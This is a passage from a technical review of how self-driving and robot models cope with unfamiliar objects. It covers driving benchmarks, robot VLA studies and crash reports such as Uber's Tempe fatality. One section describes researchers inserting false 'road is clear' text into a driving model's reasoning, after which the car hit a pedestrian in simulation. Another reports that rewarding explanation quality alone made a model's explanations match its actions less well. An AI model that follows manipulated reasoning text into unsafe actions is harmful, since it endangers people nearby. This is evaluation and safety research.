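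PlanT 2.0's input is incomplete, which weakens the comparison a little. It leaves out fences, for example, and the car hit them repeatedly when oncoming traffic left it little room. But missing information doesn't explain why the car drove into an obstacle that was in its input once the cones were removed, so better perception alone would probably not fix these models. Gerstenecker and colleagues recommend training on a wider range of obstacles and expert manoeuvres, though they had not yet tested how much that helps.

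### Cases where the models coped

The models did much better when they only had to slow down for something unfamiliar ahead. Their average loss in this category was 7.2%, which suggests they had learned more than a list of exact shapes. Braking may also transfer more easily to new objects because the car doesn't have to choose a path around them.

Results for animals depended on body shape. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras, which have long, human-like legs, than to pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD tended to detect the long-legged animals as pedestrians and placed the box around their legs. The car brakes despite the wrong label, much as it would for a mattress labelled "truck". The pedestrian error doesn't help with low, compact animals or a mattress lying flat, because they lack long legs.

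Some of the measured failures were also minor. Stickers and snow on stop signs raised SimLingo's stop-sign violations from 6% to 33% of runs, but the car still stopped, only too far before the line, which CARLA counts as a violation.

PDMLite-F2D, the rule-based expert in the last row of the results table, lost only 1.7%. This establishes that the learned models failed on routes that can be solved. It is weaker evidence that hand-written rules generalise, because Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the expert's rules to cover the new scenarios. The expert also receives full information from the simulator, which no real car has.

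### How far the simulation can be trusted

CARLA's images and traffic are only roughly realistic, and Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that their scores apply to real roads. The tested models learned mostly from CARLA's small stock of obstacles. A company with millions of kilometres of recorded driving has far more varied training data, so its cars may depend less on details such as cones. But real roads have glare, dirt and worn markings, which make perception harder than in a simulator.

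The test also has only 100 pairs across 17 classes, or about six per class, so a result for one class may rest on a handful of places in a single simulated town. The drops from 100 to 0 are too large to be chance, but a gap of a few points between two models means little. Relative changes are especially unreliable for weak models. UniAD's score for steering around objects rose by 84% on the changed routes, but only from about 7 to 13.

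Unrealistic graphics affect both routes in a pair, so they can't easily explain why a model passes one and fails the other. The results are therefore good evidence that these models learned shortcuts, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often a commercial car would hit an object like a mattress.

### Driving models that use language

Many developers hope that language will help driving systems act correctly on unfamiliar objects. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a vision-language model trained further to output actions, such as a car's path for the next few seconds. Many VLAs write a short text about the scene before they output an action. In principle, a VLA could use its general knowledge from pretraining to write that a mattress is blocking the lane and the next lane is free, and then plan a path into the free lane.

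SimLingo and Orion are both vision-language-action models, and neither did especially well on Fail2Drive. SimLingo's score fell by 23.1%, the second-largest drop among the learned models. On the changed routes, it scored slightly higher than HiP-AD and lower than TransFuser++, neither of which uses language. The models also differ in sensors, size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of language.

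Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, isolated it better by running SimLingo with and without its written text on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, another CARLA benchmark. Writing the text improved driving on 14.5% of the routes, made it worse on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest. Ling and colleagues then trained a small add-on, BLUE, that reads SimLingo's internal numbers at each frame and decides whether the model should write anything:

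| SimLingo on Bench2Drive | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Writes text on nearly every frame | 66.9% |
| Never writes text | 69.6% |
| BLUE decides (text on about 21% of frames) | 76.2% |

Language does seem useful if the model uses it at the right moments. Simple rules for choosing those moments, such as writing text only in complicated scenes, worked much worse. BLUE also cut the average time per frame from 1.4 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 39 metres, to 0.55 seconds.

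Bench2Drive, however, uses standard CARLA scenarios. On Fail2Drive's changed routes, BLUE raised SimLingo's harmonic mean from 62.2 to 65.6, but it raised the score on ordinary routes by about as much. With BLUE, the score was 22.7% lower on changed routes than on ordinary ones, compared with 23.1% lower for SimLingo alone, so BLUE improved driving overall without noticeably improving how the car handled unfamiliar situations.

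Other recent systems gained more. Ling and colleagues list a score of 74.9 on the changed routes for BevAD, which uses six cameras and no language labels. TFv6 and BridgeDrive, which combine cameras with lidar, scored 74.8 and 78.3. BridgeDrive still failed a quarter of the changed routes, compared with 5% of the ordinary ones.

### Nvidia's Alpamayo

Alpamayo-R1, a VLA from the chip company Nvidia, is more likely to be relevant to real-world driving because it learned from real driving. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes 80,000 hours of recordings from 25 countries, used for training and testing, along with 700,000 video clips whose labels explain the driver's decision. At a construction site, the model might write that it is moving right to avoid the barriers. It then plans the car's path for about the next six seconds.

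Nvidia compared a driving model that explains its decisions with a version trained on the same clips to output only paths. In an open-loop test on difficult scenes, each model proposed six paths, and Nvidia measured the average distance between the best of them and the path the human driver took. Explanations reduced that distance from 0.99 to 0.87 metres, about 12%. However, a path closer to the human one is not necessarily safer, and scoring only the best of six can make a model look better than it would in use, since a car can follow only one path.

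The closed-loop test used 75 scenes that a simulator had reconstructed from real recordings:

| Measure | Without explanations | Alpamayo-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes in which the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Scenes with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Kilometres between events, counting only encounters that were the car's fault | 0.86 ± 0.11 | 0.87 ± 0.18 |

The drop in off-road driving looks real. The paper also reports a 25% reduction in close encounters, but across 75 scenes that is a drop from about three to about two, well within the margin of error. The last measure barely changed. Nvidia chose the scenes for their dense traffic rather than for unfamiliar objects, and the other road users replayed their recorded movements without reacting to the car.

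Alpamayo-R1 also drove a test vehicle through city streets without human intervention. These drives show that the system can run in a car, but they provide little evidence about how it handles rare hazards, because the paper doesn't report the distance or number of trips. The model takes 99 milliseconds to produce each plan, including 70 to write the explanation, so speed isn't an obstacle.

One training experiment suggests that good explanations don't guarantee good driving. When Nvidia rewarded the model only for the quality of its explanations, the average grade they received from another AI model rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5. But the match between explanation and action fell from 0.62 to 0.53, and the model's paths moved slightly further from those of human drivers. Adding a reward for consistency between explanation and action raised the match to 0.85.

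### Whether the words steer the car

A model could also plan its path directly from the images and write an explanation that doesn't affect the path. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VLADriveBench* by replacing the models' text with their own and checking whether the planned path changed.

The meaning of the inserted text made almost no difference to Orion's planned path. A passage that had accompanied braking shortened the path by 0.44 metres on average, and the same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 metres. Repeating the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres. Orion's explanations usually agreed with its driving, but apparently because both responded to the same images.

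Alpamayo 1.5, the successor to Alpamayo-R1, did respond to the meaning of inserted text. On an empty road, text about a car ahead made it brake, and after about six seconds it was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. A mistake in the text can therefore cause a crash. When Nguyen and colleagues placed a pedestrian near the kerb, where the model had always stopped in time, and kept inserting text describing the road as clear, the car hit the pedestrian in all four trials. With the pedestrian in the middle of the lane, it hit them in three of four. A stopped car filling the lane was obvious enough that the false text had no effect.

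Nguyen and colleagues caution that these effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads. Alpamayo learned from real images, so CARLA's artificial ones may have weakened its vision and made it rely more on the text. The obstacles also belonged to familiar classes. Still, the pattern is worrying when the obstacle is a distant mattress, which is faint in the image and easy to describe wrongly. Alpamayo 1.5 made such mistakes on its own. On an empty suburban road in CARLA, it wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there and got stuck in all four attempts.

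The accuracy of a model's text matters if that text affects how the car drives. On *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a set of questions about cause and effect in driving scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 answered about 37% correctly, while UniDrive-VLA, another vision-language-action (VLA) driving model, answered 55%.

### Rare scenes from real roads

Waymo's open-loop benchmark, *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), has the largest body of published scores on rare real-world scenes. It contains 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each, showing situations that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. One of the benchmark's 11 categories covers debris, furniture, animals and flooded or burning roads. Another, called Spotlight, contains hand-picked difficult scenes, which Waymo found partly by using Gemini to search for rare objects.

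There is often more than one good way past an obstacle, so human raters scored three possible paths in each scene from 0 to 10. A model gets the full score s of a rated path if its own path stays close enough. Outside that zone, the score shrinks to

s × 0.1^(r − 1),

where r is the model's distance from the rated path divided by the allowed distance. The benchmark calculates this after three and five seconds, takes the best match at each time and averages the two.

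Suppose the raters gave 9 points to a path that changes lanes around a mattress. The model's path matches it at three seconds but is 2.7 metres too far to one side at five seconds. The limit at normal speed is 1.8 metres, so r is 2.7 / 1.8 = 1.5, and the score at five seconds is 9 × 0.1^0.5, or about 2.8. If neither of the other rated paths fits better, the final score is the average, (9 + 2.8) / 2 = 5.9.

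No scene can score below 4, however, so a plan to drive straight over the mattress still earns 4 points. This pushes all the averages together. *DriveMA* (2026) introduces a VLA that first names a simple manoeuvre and then plans a path to match, and compares it with planners that aren't VLAs:

| System | All categories | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | 7.54 | 6.67 |
| DiffusionLTF | 7.72 | 6.41 |
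| UniPlan | 7.78 | 6.65 |
| FROST-Drive | 7.86 | 7.09 |
| DriveMA (smaller version) | 8.06 | 7.25 |

This is the best real-world evidence in favour of VLAs, but the lead over FROST-Drive is only 0.2 points overall and 0.16 on Spotlight. Scores also vary widely among VLAs. Xu and colleagues report 7.56, 7.74 and 7.99 for three that write out their reasoning and build on the same family of language models. The best of them, Poutine, was rewarded during training for scoring well on this measure, which may explain its lead better than its use of language does.

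The overall score is a weak measure of how a model handles unfamiliar objects. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) explains that it is the average of 11 category scores, so debris and animals contribute only one eleventh. A model's overall score could improve even if the model got worse at avoiding mattresses. The test is also open-loop, so a bad plan never affects what happens next.

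Larger collections don't necessarily contain many more extreme cases. *nuReasoning* (2026) offers 20,000 clips that people checked for unusual events, but many show roadworks. Only about 80 clips (0.4%) were rated extremely rare and safety-critical.

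## Whether robots can handle unfamiliar objects

A car can get past an unfamiliar object without touching it, but a robot that has to put a waffle iron in a cupboard must grip it firmly enough and keep the lid from swinging open on the way. Recognising the waffle iron helps the robot pick it out from the other things on the worktop, but the robot still has to work out where to grip it and how hard.

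### From an image and an instruction to motion

Many general-purpose robots run on VLAs, the type of model that some driving systems also use. A recent example is π0.7, which the US company Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe two connected networks. The larger is a VLM, Google's Gemma 3, with about 4 billion internal numbers. The smaller, called the action expert, has 860 million and produces the movements. Together they work in a loop:

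1. The model receives images from up to four cameras, a few earlier frames, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "pick up the peeler".
2. The VLM turns all of this into features.
3. The action expert reads the features and outputs an action chunk, a list of 50 successive movement commands. On most of the company's robots, a chunk covers one second.
4. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of the commands, and the model starts again with new images.

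The model learns largely by copying people who steer robots by remote control. Training adjusts it to make the average of

log π(a | o, c)

as high as possible. Here a is a recorded chunk of movements, o is what the cameras and joint sensors recorded just before it, c is the instruction, and π(a | o, c) is the probability that the model gives to those movements. Training therefore rewards movements like the ones people made with the objects in the data. Nothing in the formula refers directly to how secure the grip is or whether the object survives.

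There is often more than one good way to pick something up. If half the demonstrations take a pan by its left handle and half by its right, a network that predicts the average movement will reach for the middle of the pan. The action expert avoids this with a technique called flow matching, which starts from random numbers and shifts them step by step towards one plausible movement. In training, the developers mix a real movement a with random noise n,

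x = (1 − s) · n + s · a,

where s runs from 0 to 1, and the network learns to predict a − n, the direction from the noise to the movement. Suppose the right movement is 4 cm and the noise is −1. Halfway along, x is 1.5 and the correct prediction is 5. When the robot is running, π0.7 takes five steps from the noise. If it predicts 5 each time, every step adds a fifth of that, and the value climbs from −1 to 4.

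### Why web pretraining might help

Even if none of a robot's training demonstrations include a waffle iron, its vision-language model (VLM) has probably learned from captioned pictures what one looks like. If the demonstrations teach the robot to reach for whatever object the instruction names, it might be able to follow "pick up the waffle iron" without new training.

This idea goes back to RT-2, a 2023 model from Google DeepMind, which claimed in the title of its paper that VLAs "transfer web knowledge to robotic control". RT-2 has no separate action expert, as Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in a survey of VLA designs in *GigaBrain-0.7*. Its VLM writes movements as tokens, as it does words. For example, if a gripper can move up to 10 cm in either direction and the designers divide that range into 256 steps, each token stands for a step of about 0.8 mm. Writing tokens one at a time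 is slow when a robot needs many detailed commands per second, which is one reason later designs added an action expert.

Training on robot data can erase what the vision-language model (VLM) learned from the web, much as detectors forget old classes when they learn new ones. Developers try to prevent this by mixing web data into the robot training. Ai and colleagues also stop errors in the action expert, the part that generates the robot's movements, from changing the VLM. Ye and colleagues let a weakened version of the error signal through so that the VLM can adapt a little.

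The other problem is that web data may not contain what a robot needs to know. A captioned photograph can teach a model what a waffle iron looks like, but it rarely shows how heavy one is or how loosely the lid hangs. The model may not even learn the appearance well if the object is rare on the web, as Udandarao and colleagues found for CLIP.

### What web data added to π0.5

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) describes a test of this idea on an earlier model. The company trained several versions of π0.5, each without one type of training data. The web data consisted of picture captions, questions about images and object-location tasks. In the test with unfamiliar objects, the robot had to move objects named in the instruction into a drawer. The table shows how often it followed the instruction and how often it succeeded:

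| Training data | Familiar: followed | Familiar: succeeded | Unfamiliar: followed | Unfamiliar: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| No web data | 86% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| No data from the older π0 collection of other robots | 74% | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| No data from stationary robots in many homes | 66% | 57% | 33% | 31% |

Removing the web data made almost no difference with familiar objects but lowered success with unfamiliar ones by 20 percentage points. Most of that loss seems to come from misunderstanding which object to move, because the rate of following instructions fell by 14 points. Scores in the top row are higher for unfamiliar objects, but the company describes the other test as whole cleaning jobs, such as putting dishes in the sink, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

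"Unfamiliar" here means that the object's category was missing from the robot data. The accompanying paper, *π0.5* (2025), suggests that web data helped because it contains broad knowledge of physical objects. This would include many of the test categories, so the model had probably encountered them in web data. The version without web data also started from a VLM already trained on the web, so the 20 points measure only the benefit of continuing to train on web data alongside robot data. The full contribution of web pretraining could be larger.

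Robot data mattered even more. Without recordings from stationary robots in many homes, success with unfamiliar objects fell to 31%. Without the older collection from other robots, the robot followed the instruction 67% of the time but succeeded only 49% of the time, so it often reached for the right object but failed to put it in the drawer.

### Reaching for the right object and failing to move it

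Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, built a set of 50 simulated tasks, called INT-ACT, to measure this gap. In most of them, a robot arm has to put one object on another. Each model attempts every task in 24 arrangements, three times each, and receives three scores:

- Intention is correct if the gripper comes within a small distance of the right object at any moment.
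- A grasp counts if the gripper takes hold of the right object at any moment.
- Success means that the robot completes the task.

Fang and colleagues count an object as unfamiliar if it doesn't appear in BridgeV2, the collection of robot demonstrations on which they fine-tuned their models. The unfamiliar objects include a drinks can, a keyboard and a wheel. Fang and colleagues note that π0, the predecessor of π0.5, was pretrained on private robot data, so nobody outside the company that developed it can check whether the data includes such objects.

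| Model | Original tasks: intention | Original tasks: success | Both objects unfamiliar: intention | Both objects unfamiliar: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 47.6% | 84.7% | 21.5% |
| π0 without robot pretraining | 100% | 68.1% | 91.3% | 75.7% |
| Magma | 96.5% | 29.2% | 94.1% | 23.3% |
| SpatialVLA | 100% | 39.6% | 17.7% | 3.1% |
| Octo Base | 74.7% | 8.3% | 43.7% | 0.3% |

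Fine-tuned π0 reached for the right object in 84.7% of attempts with two unfamiliar objects, but completed the task in only 21.5%. Fang and colleagues conclude that VLMs give robots a good idea of what to do, but that the robots often fail to do it. This describes π0 and Magma well, but not SpatialVLA, which mostly failed to reach for the right object when both were unfamiliar.

The second row is harder to explain. This variant started from the same pretrained VLM but learned robot control only from BridgeV2. Its success rate rose from 68.1% to 75.7% when both objects were unfamiliar. So unfamiliar objects don't always lower success, and fine-tuned π0's success rate fell despite its extra robot pretraining.

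The particular objects seem to matter more than whether the robot was trained on them. The drinks can, which isn't in BridgeV2, was generally easier to grasp than a carrot, which is common there. When Fang and colleagues replaced only the object to pick up, fine-tuned π0 succeeded in 49.3% of attempts, slightly more than on the original tasks. Success fell to 24.4% when they replaced only the object to put it on, possibly because a keyboard or a wheel is a worse place to put a carrot than a plate.

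That can't be the whole explanation, though, because in some cases changing the target also changed how often the robot grasped the same carrot or can, by up to 40%. A wheel elsewhere on the table shouldn't affect how to grip a carrot. The models had apparently learned to grip objects in particular scenes, and an unfamiliar object nearby could disrupt the movement.

### Whether empty tables flatter the models

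The original scenes contain only the object to pick up and the place to put it. A gripper that heads for either one has a fair chance of approaching the right object, and it gets credit even if it only passes close by. The intention scores are therefore probably too high, although SpatialVLA's 17.7% shows that such simple scenes don't guarantee a high score.

Fang and colleagues also tested cluttered scenes. With extra objects on the table, fine-tuned π0 had an intention score of 82.9%. When they described the target indirectly instead of naming it, the score was 89.5%. With both changes together, it fell to 38.9%, and success fell to 10.6%. In one example, they described a carrot as a rabbit's favourite vegetable and placed a toy rabbit near it, and fine-tuned π0 often moved the wrong object. All the models had trouble when an orange was next to a carton of orange juice.

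These tests covered clutter and unfamiliar objects separately, so they don't show how well a robot would find a waffle iron among pans and toasters. They do suggest that a robot would score below 84.7% in a real kitchen, especially if the person doesn't use the object's exact name.

Robot training also seems to have damaged the models' understanding of language. PaliGemma, the VLM inside π0, answered simple questions about the instructions and objects quite well before that training. Yet changing the verbs in the instructions lowered SpatialVLA's intention score from 100% to 52.1%. A robot's VLM may contain knowledge about waffle irons that isn't available for controlling the robot.

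### The right object with the wrong movement

A robot can also choose the right object but do the wrong thing with it. In June 2026, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues trained three VLAs on small sets of demonstrations with a real robot arm (*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*). In one set, the robot learned to turn a carrot by 90 degrees and to move a banana back by 5 cm. The researchers then swapped the instructions and told it to turn the banana.

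Each attempt could earn one point for touching the right object, one for the right kind of movement and one for finishing the task. π0.5 scored 95.8% of the possible points on the combinations in its training data. It scored 38.2% on the swapped combinations, not much more than the 33.3% it would get for only touching the right object. It usually repeated the movement it had learned with that object, so it moved the banana back instead of turning it.

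Tsagkas and colleagues' own model, w²VLA, scored 91.7% on the swapped combinations. It keeps the location of the object separate from the movement. To find the object, it compares the object's name with each patch of the camera image, much as CLIP compares a class name with a picture, and gives the most weight to the patches that match best. It receives the name of the skill in a later step. During training, the researchers hide the detailed image features half the time so that the model can't rely on the object's appearance to infer the movement. When they didn't hide these features, the model's score on one set of swapped combinations fell from 94.4% to 58.3%.

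Tsagkas and colleagues then gave w²VLA objects it had never handled, such as a drinks can and a tube of toothpaste in place of a corn cob and an aubergine. It chose the right object in the vast majority of attempts and the right kind of movement in all of them. Its task completion rate still fell by 16.7 percentage points, and they attribute every lost completion to the shape of the new objects. The robot had learned a path that suited one shape and had not practised adapting it to another, as it would need to do to pick up a mug after training on bottles.

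This is the most direct evidence that geometry limits robots with new objects more than recognition does, but it is thin. The researchers made only about six attempts per combination, so the drop reflects a handful of failures, and they tested only their own model on unseen objects. The π0.5 result comes from 16 demonstrations for each pair of skill and object, few enough that the model is likely to learn bad habits. A model trained on many movements with many objects may learn fewer of them.

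### π0.7 and the air fryer

Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 could follow instructions that contradicted a pattern in its large training set. In that data, robots clearing a table always put rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub. When told to do the opposite, π0.7 did much better than the company's earlier models. It also completed short tasks for which nobody had deliberately collected robot data, such as pressing the plunger of a French press and spinning a desk fan. π0.7 typically succeeded 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a different robot, and often more than 90% of the time on tasks from the training data.

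In the best-known example, a robot was told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. After a few false starts, it completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person coached it with short instructions such as "open the air fryer". The company then trained a second model on the coach's instructions to supply the steps automatically. Across five new tasks, the robot did about as well with this model as with a human coach, without any new demonstrations by remote control.

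During coaching, the person works out what the appliance is and what to do next, and the robot only has to find and move the part named in each instruction. The result is therefore good evidence that π0.7 can apply familiar movements to an unusual appliance, but weaker evidence that the robot would know how to use one without coaching.

People also disagree about how new the air fryer was to the robot. Physical Intelligence's web page on the model, *π0.7* (2026), reports that a long search through the training data found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with footage from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings. The company argues that these look quite different from the test and that the robot must have combined skills from several sources. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the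 DROID footage, an arm opens the fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to loading a sweet potato.

Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say for certain which tasks are new to a model with so much training data. They argue that this makes little practical difference, because by generalisation they mean recombining familiar skills. But it matters a lot for predicting how the model will handle the next appliance. If π0.7 depended on that one recording, its success with the air fryer is little evidence of how it would handle a waffle iron with a hinged lid.

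In one experiment that supports the company's view, removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new short tasks much more than removing a random fifth. Variety clearly helps, but the varied fifth may also have contained the recordings most similar to the test, so the experiment doesn't settle the dispute.

### Robots controlled by general-purpose models

In another approach, *MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary VLM with no training on robot demonstrations. The VLM controls the robot through small commands, such as moving the gripper forward by 12.2 mm, which conventional software turns into motion. The same VLM plans the task, monitors for mistakes and checks the result. Without training on demonstrations, it can't have learned a fixed way of handling each object.

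Li and colleagues tested MotorMind on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that changes one aspect of a task at a time. CaP-X, another system in the comparison, uses general-purpose models to write robot code with a prepared set of tools.

| System | Unchanged tasks | Objects changed | Positions changed | Average time per changed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, fine-tuned for the benchmark | 98.3% | 95.0% | 36.7% | 7 seconds |
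| π0.5, not fine-tuned for it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8 seconds |
| CaP-X, up to 10 rounds | 13.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 320 seconds |
| MotorMind | 66.7% | 46.7% | 51.7% | 249 seconds |

Fine-tuned π0.5 appears to handle changed objects very well, but its success rate fell sharply when the objects were in different places. It may have partly memorized where to reach, in which case it could pass the object test without using much information about the object. MotorMind was less accurate with changed objects and far slower, but it performed better with new positions.

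On a real robot arm, MotorMind succeeded in 95% of 120 attempts to put a blue cube, a piece of corn or a battery into a bowl or box. In half of the attempts, a person moved or replaced an object while the robot was working. The result shows the method works outside a simulator, though all three objects are small and easy to grip, and none has a lid.

*OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) gives the model even more freedom by connecting Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to the standard software engineers use to operate robots. The agent, running on Claude Opus 5, writes its own programs to read the cameras, measure objects and move the arm. In one simulated task, it knocked over a bottle of ketchup, detected from the gap between the gripper's fingers that it had missed, measured the fallen bottle and picked it up with a different grip.

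OpenRUA succeeded in 87.0% of attempts on LIBERO-PRO with changed positions and tasks. On RoboCasa365, a harder set of simulated kitchen jobs, it scored 26.3% on multi-step tasks included in the benchmark's training data and 28.1% on those held out. RLDX-1, a robot model trained on that data, scored 21.3% on the included tasks and 5.0% on the held-out ones. Chu and colleagues present this as evidence of generalisation, but OpenRUA hadn't trained on either group, so similar scores are to be expected. The benchmark also held out tasks rather than types of object.

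### Recognition errors or physical errors

Li and colleagues' breakdown of MotorMind's errors covers only the VLM's decisions, such as planning and judging whether a task is complete. The largest group of these errors came from choosing the wrong object or location, particularly when the researchers changed the objects, their positions or the wording. The breakdown has no category for a poor grip or too much force, so it can't show whether those are less common. The two systems seem to fail for different reasons, but these results don't necessarily contradict the finding that shape is the main problem.

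Chu and colleagues attributed only 27 of 413 failed attempts to perception errors. Another 46 were control errors, such as letting go of an object before the arm had arrived, and 75 involved objects or forces beyond the robot's physical limits. Some objects were nearly as wide as the open gripper, and some thin ones slipped out on the way. More than half the failures had to do with the benchmark or the simulated robot, for example because the instruction left out how far to open a drawer.

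The strength of the VLM probably explains part of the difference. MotorMind normally uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a small, fast model that chose the right next action in 36% of Li and colleagues' test questions. GPT-6 Astra chose correctly in 60%, but took almost nine seconds per question. With GPT-6 Sol, another stronger model, MotorMind's success rate on unchanged tasks rose from 66.7% to 83.3%. Better VLMs should therefore make fewer wrong choices, but they won't help when an object is too wide for the gripper.

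### Hot, sharp, fragile and living objects

None of the scores above measures harm. A robot may still count as successful if it crushes a paper cup while putting it on a shelf, and one that drops a knife gets the same zero as one that never reached it. π0.7 slices courgettes and makes espresso, which involve a blade and hot water, but those tasks were in its training data, and Ai and colleagues scored progress, success and speed. A test for harm could put force and temperature sensors inside unfamiliar objects and count how often the readings exceeded what the real object, or a person nearby, could withstand.

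The existing results still point to some dangers. In Tsagkas and colleagues' experiment, π0.5 chose the right object but repeated the movement it had learned with that object. This is harmless with a banana, but a robot that had learned to pour from a kettle and to carry a bowl might pour when told to carry the kettle, and spill boiling water. A recognition test would miss this error because the robot chose the right object.

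Many successes also depend on a second try. When Li and colleagues prevented MotorMind from revising its plan, its success rate fell from 66.7% to 36.7%. OpenRUA could pick up the ketchup bottle after knocking it over, but a wine glass would have broken. For fragile objects, it would be more useful to measure how often a robot succeeds on the first attempt without excessive force than how often it eventually succeeds.

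Some hazards don't show up in the robot's input. A hot pan can look just like a cold one, and the inputs that Ai and colleagues list for π0.7 include neither temperature nor touch. A model may be able to infer from general knowledge that a pan on a lit hob is hot, but it has to do so before the gripper closes. OpenRUA's agent can read force sensors where the robot has them. In about half of the 1,500 attempts that Chu and colleagues analysed, it wrote a program that used sensor feedback to adjust or stop a movement. In the rest, it had no such program to stop the arm mid-movement.

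Slow reactions are a particular problem around people and animals. MotorMind can monitor the scene while the arm moves, but when it detects a mistake, the robot finishes its current command before stopping. In the OpenRUA tests, the simulator paused whenever the agent was reasoning, whereas a real cat, or a child reaching for the same cup, would keep moving.

Chu and colleagues found that some of their agent's movements would have hit the table. They recommend motion limits, collision checks and emergency stops that work independently of the agent. These would prevent some injuries even when the model misjudges an object. Grip force is harder to limit, because a limit low enough for an egg may be too low for lifting a full saucepan. The system therefore has to identify what it is holding to set the right limit.

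## Failures on public roads

Much of the best evidence on how self-driving cars handle unusual objects on public roads comes from official reports. In the United States, companies report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and file a recall when they find a safety defect. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis. Its recalls are usually software updates, because it owns the cars and the defect is in their software.

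Waymo writes its own recall reports, and in several of them it gave no answer in the field for the cause of the defect. But the reports describe what the cars did, and they often give enough detail to work out which step failed:

| Failure | Step that broke | Type of object |
|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, pedestrian pushing a bicycle (2018) | Naming, and then prediction | Known classes in an unusual combination |
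| Waymo, towed pickup truck (2023) | Prediction | Known class in an unusual arrangement |
| Waymo, utility pole (2024) | Detected but dismissed | Common object in an unusual place |
| Waymo, gates and chains (2022–2024) | Detection or response | Possibly new categories |
| Waymo, flooded roads (2026) | Response | Known hazard |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes (2026) | Recognition, response or both | Known objects in an unusual arrangement |

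Most of these cases involve things the software was almost certainly built to recognise. Gates and chains are the most likely exceptions. The list isn't a random sample, because companies file recalls for faults they can describe and fix, and a single collision with debris may never lead to a recall.

### Second by second in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Uber's system sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists, and put everything else under "other", its label for unknown objects.

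The system predicted where an object would go from its past positions and the typical goal for its class. A vehicle's usual goal was to follow its lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the system assumed it would stay where it was. Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using its past positions. Two positions a second apart would have shown that the woman was walking across the road, but after each change the system had only one position and could not determine her direction from it.

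| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
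| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Radar detected the woman first, and lidar supplied the classes after that. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of her predicted paths crossed the car's, so nothing prompted the system to brake. It then planned to steer around her to the right. Three tenths of a second later, she was too far into the lane for that, and the system identified an emergency.

The car could still have stopped in time if it had predicted her path correctly a little earlier. The system limited braking to 7 m/s² and increased it by at most 5 m/s² each second, so it took 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. Under these limits, and ignoring computing delay, the car needed about 42 metres to stop at 2.6 seconds before impact, and it had about 50. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it had about 22 metres left.

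The system then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this pause, called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, while Uber relied on the human operator to take over. The system alerted the operator only when the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact. It then planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had designed it not to brake fully just to make a crash less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

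Software was only part of the cause. The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking system. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, the system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

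Neither pedestrians nor bicycles were new to the system. According to the NTSB, it never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, which its design did not account for. The "other" label made matters worse, because Uber's car treated the object it had labeled that way as stationary and lost track of its movement. Researchers who train detectors to mark unknown objects generally hope that a car will treat those objects with more care.

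After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake in an emergency without first pausing. When Uber simulated the crash with the new version, the system recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. Because the simulation repeated the crash that prompted the changes, it provides little evidence of how the system would handle other unusual pedestrians.

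### A pickup truck towed backwards

Prediction also failed in Phoenix on 11 December 2023, this time with no sign of misclassification. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

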